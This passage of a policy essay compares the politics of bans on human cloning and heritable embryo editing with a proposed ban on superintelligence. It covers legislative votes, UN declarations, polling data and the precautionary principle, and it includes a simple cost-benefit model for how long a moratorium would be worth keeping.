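In June 2007 Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a narrower ban, with up to ten years in prison for implanting a cloned embryo. The White House opposed it in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2007) because it would have permitted cloning for research. Space Daily's *US House Defeats Cloning Bill* reports that Dave Weldon, who had written the total bans, said a partial ban was worse than none in this case. The bill needed two-thirds of the votes and lost by 204 to 213. Republicans opposed it by 182 to 14, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 439*.

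Members of the President's Council on Bioethics disagreed about research cloning. Seven would have allowed it with regulation, seven would have banned it, and three wanted a moratorium. Those who wanted a ban joined the three in recommending a four-year moratorium, forming a majority of ten. The Council warned that if Congress kept failing to pass a ban "that nearly everyone supports", it would in effect show that the public was willing to let reproductive cloning stay legal.

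### The same quarrel at the United Nations

France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. Costa Rica, the United States and dozens of other countries wanted it to cover all human cloning, while Belgium, Britain, China, Japan and others wanted to let each country decide whether to allow cloning for research. In November 2003, a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to put off the debate for two years, according to the chronology in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. A year later, diplomats gave up on a treaty and began work on a non-binding declaration.

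The United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning calls on governments to prohibit every form of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. A government that opposes all cloning can read this as a total ban, while one that funds cloning research can say its research is compatible with dignity. The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Another 36 members were absent, according to The Washington Times (2005), so fewer than half of the 191 member states voted for it.

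Several of the 34 governments that voted against the declaration also opposed reproductive cloning. In the committee vote three weeks earlier, recorded in the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005), Britain called reproductive cloning an "abhorrent prospect" and voted no. Canada and Norway, which prohibited both kinds of cloning at home, also voted no. Singapore's delegate said that everyone wanted to ban reproductive cloning, but that countries opposed to medical research had "hijacked" the issue.

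The Council of Europe got a binding protocol against human cloning partly by taking no position on cloning cells for research and letting each country define "human being" for itself. Even so, only 23 of its 47 members had ratified it by 2017.

Starting in 2008, UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, tried to revive the idea of a treaty. Langlois, who attended some of the meetings, describes a working group that recommended a treaty, withdrew the recommendation the next year and then made it again. Germany, which had asked for a treaty in 2001, now preferred to leave things as they were. The chair of the expert committee concluded that states would never reach consensus because they disagreed about the status of the embryo. The experts called for a ban again in 2015, but nothing practical had come of it when Langlois wrote.

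### The laws that did pass

National parliaments were more successful because a majority in each country could decide the question about embryos for itself. Britain banned reproductive cloning but permitted cloning for research. Japan decided in 2004 to allow research cloning under strict conditions. France, Germany and Canada went further and banned creating cloned embryos, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*.

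Christianity Today's *Cloning Report Breeds Confusion* (2004) reported that nine US states had banned reproductive cloning. Connecticut later banned it in a law that also funded stem cell research. There was still no federal ban when the House voted in 2007. The Food and Drug Administration had claimed authority over cloning in 1998 and said it would not allow the practice, but DeGette thought a law was necessary.

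Langlois notes that most of the national laws name the technique that produced Dolly rather than cloning in general, so they don't cover newer methods.

### Twenty-five years of the same answer

Gallup has asked Americans almost every year since 2001 whether cloning humans is morally acceptable. The table gives selected years, in per cent.

| Year | Cloning humans is acceptable | Cloning humans is wrong | Cloning animals is acceptable |
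|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 7 | 88 | 31 |
| 2006 | 8 | 88 | 29 |
| 2010 | 9 | 88 | 31 |
| 2014 | 13 | 83 | 34 |
| 2018 | 16 | 81 | 40 |
| 2022 | 11 | 85 | 38 |
| 2026 | 9 | 86 | 27 |

Acceptance of human cloning rose slowly to a peak of 16% in 2018, then fell almost back to where it began. It stayed within a nine-point range over 25 years, so opinion has been far steadier than it was on autonomous weapons in China or Turkey. Fewer than half of Republicans and of Democrats accept human cloning. If a law needs steady public feeling behind it, few laws could have had better support than a ban on cloning babies.

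Opinion on research was much less clear, and a legislator could have found a poll to support either bill. In May 2002, 90% of Americans opposed cloning intended to produce a birth and 61% opposed cloning human embryos for medical research. But 59% favoured cloning human organs or body parts for transplants, and Gallup's *Cloning Humans Turn Off Most Americans* reports that most people accepted medical research on stem cells from embryos. In January 2003, 59% wanted a ban on human cloning, while 34% wanted to allow cloning for research.

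Gallup asks whether cloning is wrong but not why, so its steady figures don't distinguish people who object only because most of the pregnancies would fail from people who would object even to safe cloning. Experience hasn't tested these views either. Many people changed their minds about in vitro fertilisation after healthy children were born, but no cloned child is known to have been born.

### Why there are no cloned babies

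There is still no good evidence that anyone has cloned a baby. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raelian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned baby in December 2002 but never proved it. The Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori claimed that year that a cloned pregnancy was under way, but he never proved that either.

The law explains only part of this. Most American states had no ban in 2004, and the President's Council found that the country's fertility clinics were largely unregulated. A doctor who tried to clone a person in one of those states would have risked a fight with the Food and Drug Administration, but no statute specifically forbade it.

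The medical danger probably mattered more. At the failure rate seen in animals, a doctor who started cloned pregnancies in ten women could expect less than one live birth, and the child might well be disabled. Few doctors would risk their careers at those odds, and a patient who just wanted a baby had safer ways to try for one.

Some people did want human cloning. The Center for Public Integrity reported that fifty women had volunteered to carry cloned embryos for one group, and that a wealthy couple whose ten-year-old daughter had died promised the group money. That was enough demand for someone to try it, but far too little to support an industry.

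Scientific and industry groups also opposed human reproductive cloning. Sixty-three science academies urged the UN to ban it but allow cloning for research (Lorenzi, *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN*). The Biotechnology Industry Organization (1998) declared that it had always opposed cloning a human being. These positions were presumably sincere, but the companies gave up little by taking them. They wanted stem cells, not babies, and condemning reproductive cloning helped them defend the research they cared about.

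Law, danger, weak demand and professional disapproval all discouraged cloning at once, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Danger seems the most important, because it also reduces demand and explains much of the disapproval. Nobody will know whether the argument from dignity can deter people by itself unless cloning becomes reliable.

Bond's prediction about enforcement has held up poorly so far. Scientists have since cloned human embryos, but no birth of a human clone has been confirmed. *The Threat of Human Cloning* (The New Atlantis, 2015), which argues against all cloning, reported the cloning of the embryos. A rule against implantation therefore looks more practical than he expected, although few laboratories have had cloned embryos to misuse.

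### What carries over to AI

The people who signed the superintelligence statement are in a similar position to the senators of 1998. They agree on a short sentence for different reasons, and those reasons will divide them when someone drafts a law. Those who think training a very powerful system is itself too dangerous may see a rule that covers only its release as worse than nothing. Others will refuse any limit on research that might cure diseases. If each group prefers no law to the other's bill, overwhelming public support won't be enough to pass one. Campaigners would do well to find out early which compromises their allies could accept.

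The absence of cloned babies is much weaker evidence that a ban on AI would last. Implanting an embryo is a single act, which DeGette's bill defined in one sentence, while developers could reach superintelligence through many improvements with no obvious last step. A cloned child would be visible, and a DNA test could prove that the child was a clone, but a training run takes place inside a data centre and may look like any other. The biggest difference is money, because no large company or army wanted cloned babies, while many want more capable AI.

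Research cloning is a better comparison, because scientists, companies and patients supported it. Many people thought it deeply wrong, and some countries banned it. But the objections didn't lead to a federal ban in the United States or a binding UN treaty, and scientists in countries that allowed the research went on to make cloned human embryos.

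## What happened when gene editing of embryos was made to wait for public agreement?

Leading scientists first tried to control the gene editing of embryos by asking one another to wait until the public agreed, whereas lawmakers had tried to ban cloning. In December 2015 the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington about CRISPR, a cheap and fairly accurate way of changing chosen stretches of DNA. The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) gives the conclusions of the twelve organisers, who were chaired by the biologist David Baltimore. They supported laboratory research on embryos and thought existing regulators could handle treatments that edit a patient's own body cells. They were worried about heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that later generations inherit the change.

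They wrote that it would be "irresponsible" to use heritable editing in the clinic until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The superintelligence statement of 2025 also sets both a scientific condition and a public one.

Some of the organisers' reasons would matter less as the technique improved, such as the risk that CRISPR cuts DNA in the wrong place or changes only some of an embryo's cells (mosaicism). Others would remain even if editing worked perfectly. Inherited changes would spread beyond the country that allowed them, rich parents might buy their children advantages, and some people object to altering human evolution on purpose. The second condition gave those objections some weight.

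### Whose agreement?

The organisers didn't say whose consensus they meant or who would announce it. They observed that all nations share the human genome, which suggests the agreement should be worldwide, but also that each nation makes its own laws. They asked the academies to create a permanent forum where scientists would meet with patients, disabled people, faith leaders and members of the public. The forum could have made recommendations but would have had no authority to declare the question settled.

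They came closest to measuring consensus when they mentioned many nations' bans as one reason why the conditions did not yet hold. Bans are reasonable evidence of disagreement. But if a legislature waited for consensus before repealing its own ban, that ban would count as part of the evidence that consensus was lacking.

R. Alta Charo, a law professor who helped organise the second summit, thought the condition couldn't be met. Issues in Science and Technology's *Human Genome Editing* quotes her asking how a global consensus would be calculated, whether by majority, polling or voting, and concluding that it was "simply impossible". Carolyn Riley Chapman, a geneticist and ethicist at New York University, doubted that even one country could reach consensus. In The Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don't Expect 'Broad Societal Consensus'*, she noted that people who regard an embryo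 as a person will reject any technique that discards embryos. Those who accept editing for serious diseases would still disagree about which diseases count as serious.

If Chapman is right, the condition turns a moratorium into a permanent ban without anyone having argued for one. Safety data will not win over people who object on principle, and a strict consensus rule gives them a veto.

Françoise Baylis, a philosopher at Dalhousie University and one of the twelve organisers, has defended the condition more persistently than anyone. In *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus*, Baylis (2017) argued that consensus doesn't require unanimity and looked for models in communities that decide this way. Quakers try to find a shared direction, which not every member has to endorse fully. A women's peace camp considered a decision consensual if no one felt misunderstood or denied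 a proper hearing. Baylis admitted that she couldn't fully explain how anyone would recognise such a consensus in a whole society. Members of a small group can tell one another that they feel heard, but a country of millions needs representatives, and people will argue about who they should be.

Replying to Chapman, Baylis cited the fourteen-day limit on embryo research and the prohibition on reproductive cloning as examples of existing broad consensus. Neither example helps her much. The British Parliament voted for the fourteen-day limit over strong objections, and much of the acceptance seems to have come afterwards. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed the limit in its guidelines, which supports Baylis's warning that such agreements are fragile. Nearly everyone in Washington agreed that cloning a baby was wrong, but Congress still passed no law against it.

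### Fourteen months

The American academies dropped the condition before anyone had tested it. In February 2017 a committee they had set up concluded that clinical trials of heritable editing "should be permitted" for compelling reasons and under strict oversight. The committee wanted the public to keep contributing views, but it didn't make trials wait for consensus. Baylis called this an about-face and noted that most of the committee's members hadn't signed the 2015 statement. She also noted that the committee had changed the question left to the public, from whether anyone should edit embryos for reproduction at all to whether editing should go beyond medicine to enhancement, meaning changes that give a healthy child some advantage.

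The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an influential British body, also decided in 2018 that heritable editing could be acceptable in some circumstances. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* records that both groups wanted extensive public participation. The German Ethics Council noticed a subtle shift in opinion, according to *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*. The older view was that heritable editing should not be allowed while its risks were unknown, which left open whether it should be allowed once scientists understood them. The newer view was that it should be allowed at that point.

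On 25 November 2018, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited human embryos and that a woman had given birth to twin girls from those embryos. He had tried to disable a gene that helps HIV enter cells, so that the girls would resist infection. There is no proof that it worked, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). He served three years in prison for illegal medical practice, according to an extract posted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

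Many of He's critics accused him of ignoring the 2015 condition. Baltimore repeated that editing had to wait for safety and "broad societal consensus". But the second summit's organising committee, which Baltimore chaired, left that phrase out of the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018). The committee condemned He's work for its weak medical justification, poor design, secrecy and failure to protect the people involved. It still thought trials would be premature, but called for a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them. Its criteria for eventual use included "attention to societal effects", and it expected public acceptability to vary from country to country.

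He could even have claimed some public support. *MIT Technology Review* reported at the time that about 60% of Chinese respondents to a Sun Yat-sen University poll favoured legalising edited children if the aim was to treat or prevent disease. Few would say this excused him, but if nobody is responsible for deciding whether the public agrees, anyone with a favourable poll can claim that it does.

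### Consensus comes back, then becomes dialogue

Three weeks after the news, the presidents of the two American academies and the Chinese Academy of Sciences called for global standards so that embryo editing could move ahead safely and ethically, according to Michigan Public (2018). Baylis pointed out that they wanted broad agreement on how to proceed, and no longer on whether to proceed.

The demand for consensus returned in March 2019, when eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium. Eric Lander, who had helped organise the 2015 summit, led the group, which included the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* explains that the moratorium would have covered only clinical use, so laboratory research could continue as long as nobody transferred an edited embryo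 to a uterus. Each nation would voluntarily pledge to allow clinical use only under certain conditions. European Scientist's *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable gene editing* lists societal consensus as a condition that applied whatever else a country had done. The group asked for consensus "in the nation", which partly answered the question of whose agreement counts.

The presidents of the American academies changed their emphasis again. In a letter published alongside the commentary, they and the head of the Royal Society asked for "broad societal consensus before making any decisions", according to a press report reproduced in HOWRB's *After China's gene-edited baby debacle, CRISPR scientists want a moratorium* (2019).

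Jennifer Doudna, who shared the discovery of CRISPR editing with Charpentier and had called for a moratorium in 2015, didn't sign. She told Scientific American, in *Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Editing Inherited Genes*, that the time for one had passed and that scientists who broke the rules should lose their funding and laboratories. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, thought existing laws were already stricter than a voluntary pledge. Sarah Norcross, whose charity publishes BioNews, doubted that a moratorium would have deterred He Jiankui, because he had acted secretly and against a clear scientific consensus. She was probably right about him, but a company can't easily sell a treatment in secret, and a moratorium can still restrain clinics, investors and universities that work openly.

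Later bodies asked for less than public agreement. An international commission set up by the American academies and the Royal Society reported in 2020 and called for "extensive societal dialogue", as *A virtual deliberative public engagement study on heritable genome editing* notes. In July 2021, the World Health Organization's expert committee recommended a registry of research, a way to report illegal or unsafe work, and more public education and engagement, but it didn't make consensus a condition of use. At the third summit, in London in March 2023, the organisers declared that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". They described public discussion as important for resolving whether anyone should use it, which reopened a question the 2018 statement had largely passed over, but they didn't require agreement either.

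A dialogue requirement is much easier to satisfy, because people can talk at length and end up as divided as they began. *Human genome editing*, an article on how to prevent rogue actors, defends this weaker standard. It argues that general agreement on every issue may never come, so the public should have a chance to take part and be heard. That is a fair aim, but it gives the public less than the power to refuse. *The need to set explicit goals for human germline gene editing* traces the same shift in international reports since 2015, from whether to edit embryos towards the rules for doing it.

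### The laws that did the work

Laws have restrained clinics far more than the consensus condition has, and the main ones don't mention public agreement. The oldest is Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on medicine and human rights opened for signature in 1997, long before CRISPR. It allows people to modify the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if they don't aim to change the genome of any descendants. The second condition covers only intended changes, so a cancer treatment that accidentally altered a patient's sperm wouldn't break it. The ban has no exception for safe editing and no end date. By 2019 the convention bound 29 countries, but not Britain or Germany, which never ratified it.

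The United States has no statute that makes heritable editing a crime. Congress relies instead on a rider, a clause attached to the annual law that funds the government, which it first passed about two weeks after the 2015 summit. A company that wants to test a new treatment on people must apply to the Food and Drug Administration, and can normally begin after thirty days if the agency doesn't object. The rider forbids the agency to accept an application that involves an embryo with a heritable modification, so the thirty days never start. Strong safety data can't change this, because officials may not look at them. The rider lapses unless Congress renews it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill, but the full committee restored it within two weeks.

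The rider covers clinical trials but not laboratory work. Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen explained in an article carried by Jewish World Review that privately funded scientists may still edit human embryos in a dish.

China had little more than guidelines on embryo editing when He Jiankui did his experiment. Its legislature later amended the criminal law, effective March 2021, to punish anyone who implants an edited embryo if the circumstances are serious. The Guardian (2026) counts 70 countries with laws against heritable editing and none that allows it.

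South Africa came close to being an exception. Its research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates asked for wider consultation. Wits University reports that a national dialogue in October 2026 reached no decision. One speaker, the law professor Donrich Thaldar, proposed treating heritable editing as part of constitutionally protected reproductive freedom. This would shift the burden of justification from those who want to use it, where the 2015 condition placed it, to those who want to restrict it.

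Britain has already shown how a society can consent to one kind of inherited change. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, have a few genes of their own, and faults in those genes can cause fatal diseases. Doctors can replace a mother's faulty mitochondria with a donor's, which her daughters can then pass on to their own children. In February 2015, after a public consultation, the House of Commons voted by 382 to 128 to allow this for mitochondrial disease, and the licensing authority approved its use in December 2016. The vote was not a consensus, but it was clear what Parliament had allowed, for which diseases and by whose authority, and a later Parliament could reverse the decision.

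A national rule didn't stop people from going elsewhere. In 2016 a child was born in Mexico from a similar procedure. A New York clinic had modified the embryo, and the doctors transferred it abroad to avoid American law.

### Companies arrive

For several years after He's announcement, few people wanted to repeat his experiment openly, but by 2025 some investors did. Fortune (2025) reported that Preventive, an American company, had raised $30 million, partly from Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) quotes Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, as saying that preventive editing could be among the century's most important health technologies "if proven to be safe". His statement includes the first condition set in 2015, safety, but not the second, public agreement.

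Two other companies, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, soon shut down because of money troubles and internal conflict, according to a press extract posted by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing. Bootstrap Bio had considered trials in Honduras, where it might have avoided American regulation, and Manhattan Genomics had planned to start with monkeys. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, launched Origin Genomics in March 2026. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that the new company was testing its technique on cells by September. Other American scientists had meanwhile edited embryos more precisely, though not for pregnancies, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*.

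In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) lists their reasons, including safety and the lack of a compelling medical need or ethical consensus. The organisations wanted stronger legal prohibitions and proposed denying funding, academic credit, equipment and materials to anyone who went ahead without approval. Their members mostly develop treatments for patients' own body cells, so they would give up very little, and the organisations said openly that a scandal over edited babies could damage trust in their whole field. The biotechnology industry was in a similar position when it condemned reproductive cloning.

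The three organisations haven't been consistent about when the moratorium should end. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), their joint reply to the new companies, calls for keeping heritable editing off-limits until there are robust governance, a compelling medical justification and safety data across several generations, but it does not require consensus. That condition returns in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026), in which Smith and Hunt want to wait until "society reaches a consensus on its use". Hunt is chief executive of the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine.

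The demand for data across generations may be the strictest of these conditions. The joint reply asks for tests on non-human primates. Macaques take about four years to mature, so researchers who began today would need most of the ten years to observe even two generations. The proposed moratorium could easily last longer than ten years, whatever the public thought.

### Curing disease and raising intelligence

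Support for embryo editing in polls varies widely by purpose. In 2018 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether changing an unborn baby's genetic characteristics for each of several purposes was "an appropriate use of medical technology" or "taking medical technology too far". It asked similar questions in 20 countries and territories in 2019 and 2020. The table shows the percentage who called each use appropriate.

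| Purpose of changing the baby's genes | United States, 2018 | Median of 20 places, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a serious disease or condition the baby would have at birth | 72 | 70 |
| Reducing the risk of a serious disease later in life | 60 | 60 |
| Making the baby more intelligent | 19 | 14 |

The 53-point American gap between the top and bottom rows reflects a difference in substance between the questions, not a framing effect. People can explain why they accept curing a fatal disease but reject raising a healthy child's intelligence. The international medians follow the same order. Most people object to a use of the technique rather than to the technique itself. If they simply recoiled from edited embryos, as Leon Kass thought they recoiled from clones, the purpose would hardly matter.

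Opinion is less settled on other points. In the same international survey, a median of 63% called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, although most people approved of what such research might achieve. In the American survey, 65% said that editing would go too far if developing it meant testing on human embryos, which it almost certainly does. Since 72% accepted editing to treat a disease the baby would have at birth, at least 37% (72 + 65 − 100) must have approved of the treatment while rejecting the way to develop it. When Pew asked Americans in 2021 whether widespread editing to greatly reduce babies' risk of serious disease would be good or bad for society, 30% answered good, 30% bad and 39% weren't sure. Support looked much weaker than the earlier 60% when people could say they were unsure and were asked about society at large.

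Pew's main questions also didn't mention the alternatives. Couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can often have several embryos made by IVF, test them and implant a healthy one. Even when both parents carry cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a 75% chance of not having the disease. Cases in which every embryo would inherit the disease are very rare. Some of the 72% might prefer embryo selection to editing if they were offered both, which would be another choice-set effect.

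Agreement across countries is even harder to reach. In India, 64% of respondents thought it appropriate to edit a baby for intelligence, more than four times the international median. Anyone claiming a global consensus against enhancement would have to show that it includes these respondents or explain why their views don't count.

On one reading, the United States had already met the second condition in 2018 for one application, treating serious disease present at birth. Nobody with any authority announced this, and nobody explained why 72% was too few, but the safety problems were serious enough that neither was necessary.

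### What a buy-in rule would have to settle

The demand for "strong public buy-in" before anyone builds superintelligence leaves open most of what the summit organisers left open in 2015, and it is vaguer about what the public would be approving. The organisers asked for consensus about "the proposed application", so people could approve of an edit for Huntington's disease without approving of one for height. Superintelligence is a general capability, and a single system might cure diseases, replace workers and design weapons. Someone who wants only the cures has no obvious way to answer yes or no. A poll about medicine would probably get very different answers from a poll about control, and both pollsters could claim to have measured buy-in. A workable rule would need one question, fixed in advance, about the capability as a whole.

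It would also need somebody to decide. The British vote on mitochondrial donation is a better model than the 2015 statement, because an elected legislature consulted the public, voted on a defined proposal and left a regulator to apply the result. Citizens' juries could inform such a vote but not replace it. A vote would be less than the consensus Baylis wants, and a narrow majority might not count as strong buy-in. Lawmakers could require a larger majority or two votes some years apart.

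The people the condition restrains should not have the power to waive it. Scientists wrote the 2015 condition, and within fourteen months a scientific committee had recommended going ahead without it. Its members presumably acted in good faith, since they thought they could prevent terrible diseases. AI developers will have equally sincere reasons and far more money at stake. If the condition is in a statute, they will at least have to persuade a legislature to remove it.

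The American rider and the superintelligence statement also have opposite defaults. The rider lapses unless Congress renews it, so its opponents need only block a renewal, while the prohibition in the statement would continue until the public consents. That gives people who are uneasy much stronger protection but is much harder on patients who might be waiting for a cure, so the statement's supporters would have to justify keeping a ban in place when no one acts.

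Ten years of embryo editing can't show whether scientists would respect a requirement for public agreement once experts considered the technique ready, which is the only situation in which the requirement would make a difference. So far, the technique has never been safe enough for most scientists to want to use it, and few couples have needed it.

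## Does the precautionary principle supply the reason that unease lacks?

Doctors have avoided cloning people and editing babies mainly because experiments showed how badly a child could be hurt. Nobody can run such an experiment on superintelligence, because it doesn't exist yet. Supporters of an early ban can appeal instead to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious threat before anyone has proved that the threat is real. The most demanding of these rules would require the developer of a new capability to show that it won't do harm, rather than requiring an uneasy public to show that it will.

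### A weak version and a strong one

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed on in 1992. Under it, when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment.

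This weak version says that lack of proof is not a reason to wait, but it doesn't require anyone to ban anything. If it applied to AI, a minister could not refuse to consider any limits until someone had proved the danger, but could still study the evidence and decide that a ban would cost too much.

The strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) writes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that it requires governments to regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. He adds in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that, unlike the weak version, it isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage.

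The first condition in the superintelligence statement, scientific consensus on safety, works like the strong version. The second, public buy-in, has no counterpart in either version, because even the strong version allows work to go ahead once a developer has proved that a system is safe, however the public feels about it.

### Risks on every side

Sunstein accepts the weak version. He objects that the strong one leads "in no direction at all", because doing nothing is risky too. If a regulator demands years of tests before approving a drug, some patients will die waiting for a drug that works, but if it approves the drug early, some may die of side effects. A rule against creating any risk that nobody has ruled out would forbid both choices. It would also forbid a ban on superintelligence, because the ban's supporters can't rule out that it might leave diseases uncured or give the lead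 to a government that ignores it.

People who invoke the strong version rarely feel paralysed, and Sunstein thinks this is because they notice only some of the risks. They pay attention to dangers that are easy to picture, but not to the people who would have been cured, who are known only as statistics. They may also assume that whatever is natural is safe, which Sunstein examines in *Precautions & nature* (2008). In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that societies worry about different things largely because people take their cues from one another. European governments wanted precautions against modified food while the American government wanted proof of danger, but France and Germany asked for more proof before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

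This objection is especially serious for a ban that starts from unease. If the danger that is easiest to picture determines which technology must be proven safe, the principle only restates that unease in legal terms.

In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), Sunstein proposes balancing costs against benefits instead. That works well for road safety, where officials have decades of accident records, but a technology that doesn't exist has no record. Sunstein partly allows for this, and *Laws of Fear* also defends a narrow principle against catastrophic risks.

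### Precaution against catastrophe only

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner developed a principle of this kind in a 2006 paper, which *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) calls seminal. Gardiner took from John Rawls the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who always followed this rule would never cross a road, so Gardiner applies it only when people have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and couldn't accept some of the possible outcomes of the other options.

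He also requires the threat to be realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that scholars who disagree about nearly everything else about the principle seem to agree on this. Without that requirement, anyone could defeat a precaution by imagining a catastrophe that the precaution might cause.

These limits remove much of the paralysis Sunstein describes, since a delayed drug and human extinction are not comparable risks. They also make the principle harder to use against AI than campaigners might expect. Nobody has a reliable probability for a disaster caused by superintelligence, and human extinction is unacceptable. But while a healthy person in a rich country may be content with life as it is, people with incurable diseases care a great deal about what a more capable system might discover, and a ban would bind both.

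Maximin also can't be used to choose between two options whose worst outcomes are equally bad. Suppose a ban could end with a secretive government building superintelligence with fewer safeguards than today's companies would use. The worst possible outcome would then be extinction with or without the ban. Supporters of a ban would first have to show that it would hold, or at least make extinction less likely. That requires estimating probabilities, which maximin was supposed to avoid.

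### What a delay has to be worth

Even rough estimates can show what people are disagreeing about. Suppose a moratorium lasts T years and costs B a year in lost benefits. Let p be the chance of a grave loss if development goes ahead, L the size of that loss, and q the chance that the delay averts a loss that would otherwise happen. The moratorium is worth having if

p × q × L > B × T

One year's benefits from the technology are the unit, so B = 1. The grave loss is assumed to be as bad as losing a thousand years of those benefits, so L = 1,000. The table shows the longest moratorium that would be worth the benefits lost during it, under four sets of illustrative assumptions.

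| Chance of grave loss (p) | Chance that delay averts it (q) | Expected loss averted (p × q × L) | Longest worthwhile moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 40 | 40 years |
| 10% | 5% | 5 | 5 years |
| 1% | 40% | 4 | 4 years |
| 1% | 5% | 0.5 | 6 months |

People who agree on how terrible the loss would be can still disagree about whether to wait six months or forty years. Several arguments about the superintelligence statement are about q. If Dean Ball is right that a ban would block the safety research, q is small. It would also be smaller if a rival country kept building or if companies could easily evade the law.

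The table holds q fixed, but it should depend on how long researchers have to work. Suppose a five-year delay has a 25% chance of averting the loss, a ten-year delay 35% and a twenty-year delay 39%, with the chance rising more slowly over time because the easiest safety research comes first. With p at 10% and L at 1,000, the delays avert expected losses of 25, 35 and 39. Subtracting the benefits given up leaves net gains of 20, 25 and 19. All three delays are better than no moratorium, and the ten-year delay has the largest net gain.

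Public sentiment is good evidence about L. Engineers can't tell people how bad it would be to live in comfort under machines they couldn't overrule, and if most people would regard that as a disaster, a government should count it as one. Sentiment can also help estimate B, because people can judge how much they value cheaper goods or longer lives, though not how much of either the technology would deliver.

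Unease is a poor guide to p and q, which depend on how machines and governments will behave. Strong feelings can also make people less sensitive to differences in probability. The psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and only $10 for a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, the answers were $1 and $18, which is much closer to what the odds justify. People's feelings about extinction are presumably more like their feelings about the shock than about losing $20.

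Experts disagree about p as well, but they can give reasons and make predictions that others can check. Unease may help them decide what to investigate, but officials should then rely on what the experts find. Otherwise, officials might count the same feeling twice. If public horror leads officials to double both L and p, the case for a moratorium becomes four times as strong without any new fact about the technology.

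### Why "forever" needs another argument

The left side of the inequality has a ceiling because q can't exceed 1. With p at 10% and L at 1,000, even a perfectly effective delay averts an expected loss of only 100, so no moratorium longer than a century could pay for itself. The cost of a permanent ban keeps growing. (Giving less weight to distant benefits would limit that cost, but it would also shrink whatever part of L lies in the distant future.)

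A permanent ban can still make sense if the benefits are close to nothing, or if no amount of research could reduce the danger and the danger exceeds everything the technology could ever offer. A third argument doesn't depend on danger. Suppose people think that living with superintelligence would be wrong however safe it was, and that each year of it would be a wrong of size W. An effective ban lasting T years avoids a wrong of W × T and gives up benefits of B × T. T cancels out, so if W is greater than B, a ban of any length is justified.

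Neither p nor q appears in that comparison, because the wrong is certain if the thing exists. A moratorium would only postpone the wrong. Someone who believes this needs to persuade others, including people whose lives might depend on B, that W is larger than B, and the precautionary principle won't help with that.

### Modified crops: public concern against scientific advice

European governments spent years citing risk to justify restricting genetically modified crops, although risk wasn't the only objection. The EU's treaties make the precautionary principle a basis of its environmental policy. Carter and Peterson quote an EU description of the principle as "enabling rapid response in the face of a possible danger" and find it unhelpfully vague as a decision rule.

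In 1998 the EU approved a maize that produces its own insecticide, and European farmers have grown almost no other genetically modified crop since. The next year several governments announced that they would block further approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU gave no new approvals until 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, and in 2006 a panel found that the EU had caused undue delay and that several member states had imposed bans without a proper risk assessment.

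The EU's own scientific advisers gave the bans little support. The European Food Safety Authority repeatedly found no new evidence of danger that would justify national bans. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 25 years of research by more than 500 independent groups and concluded that modified crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. In an EU survey that year, about 70% of Europeans called modified food fundamentally unnatural, an objection that more safety data would hardly answer.

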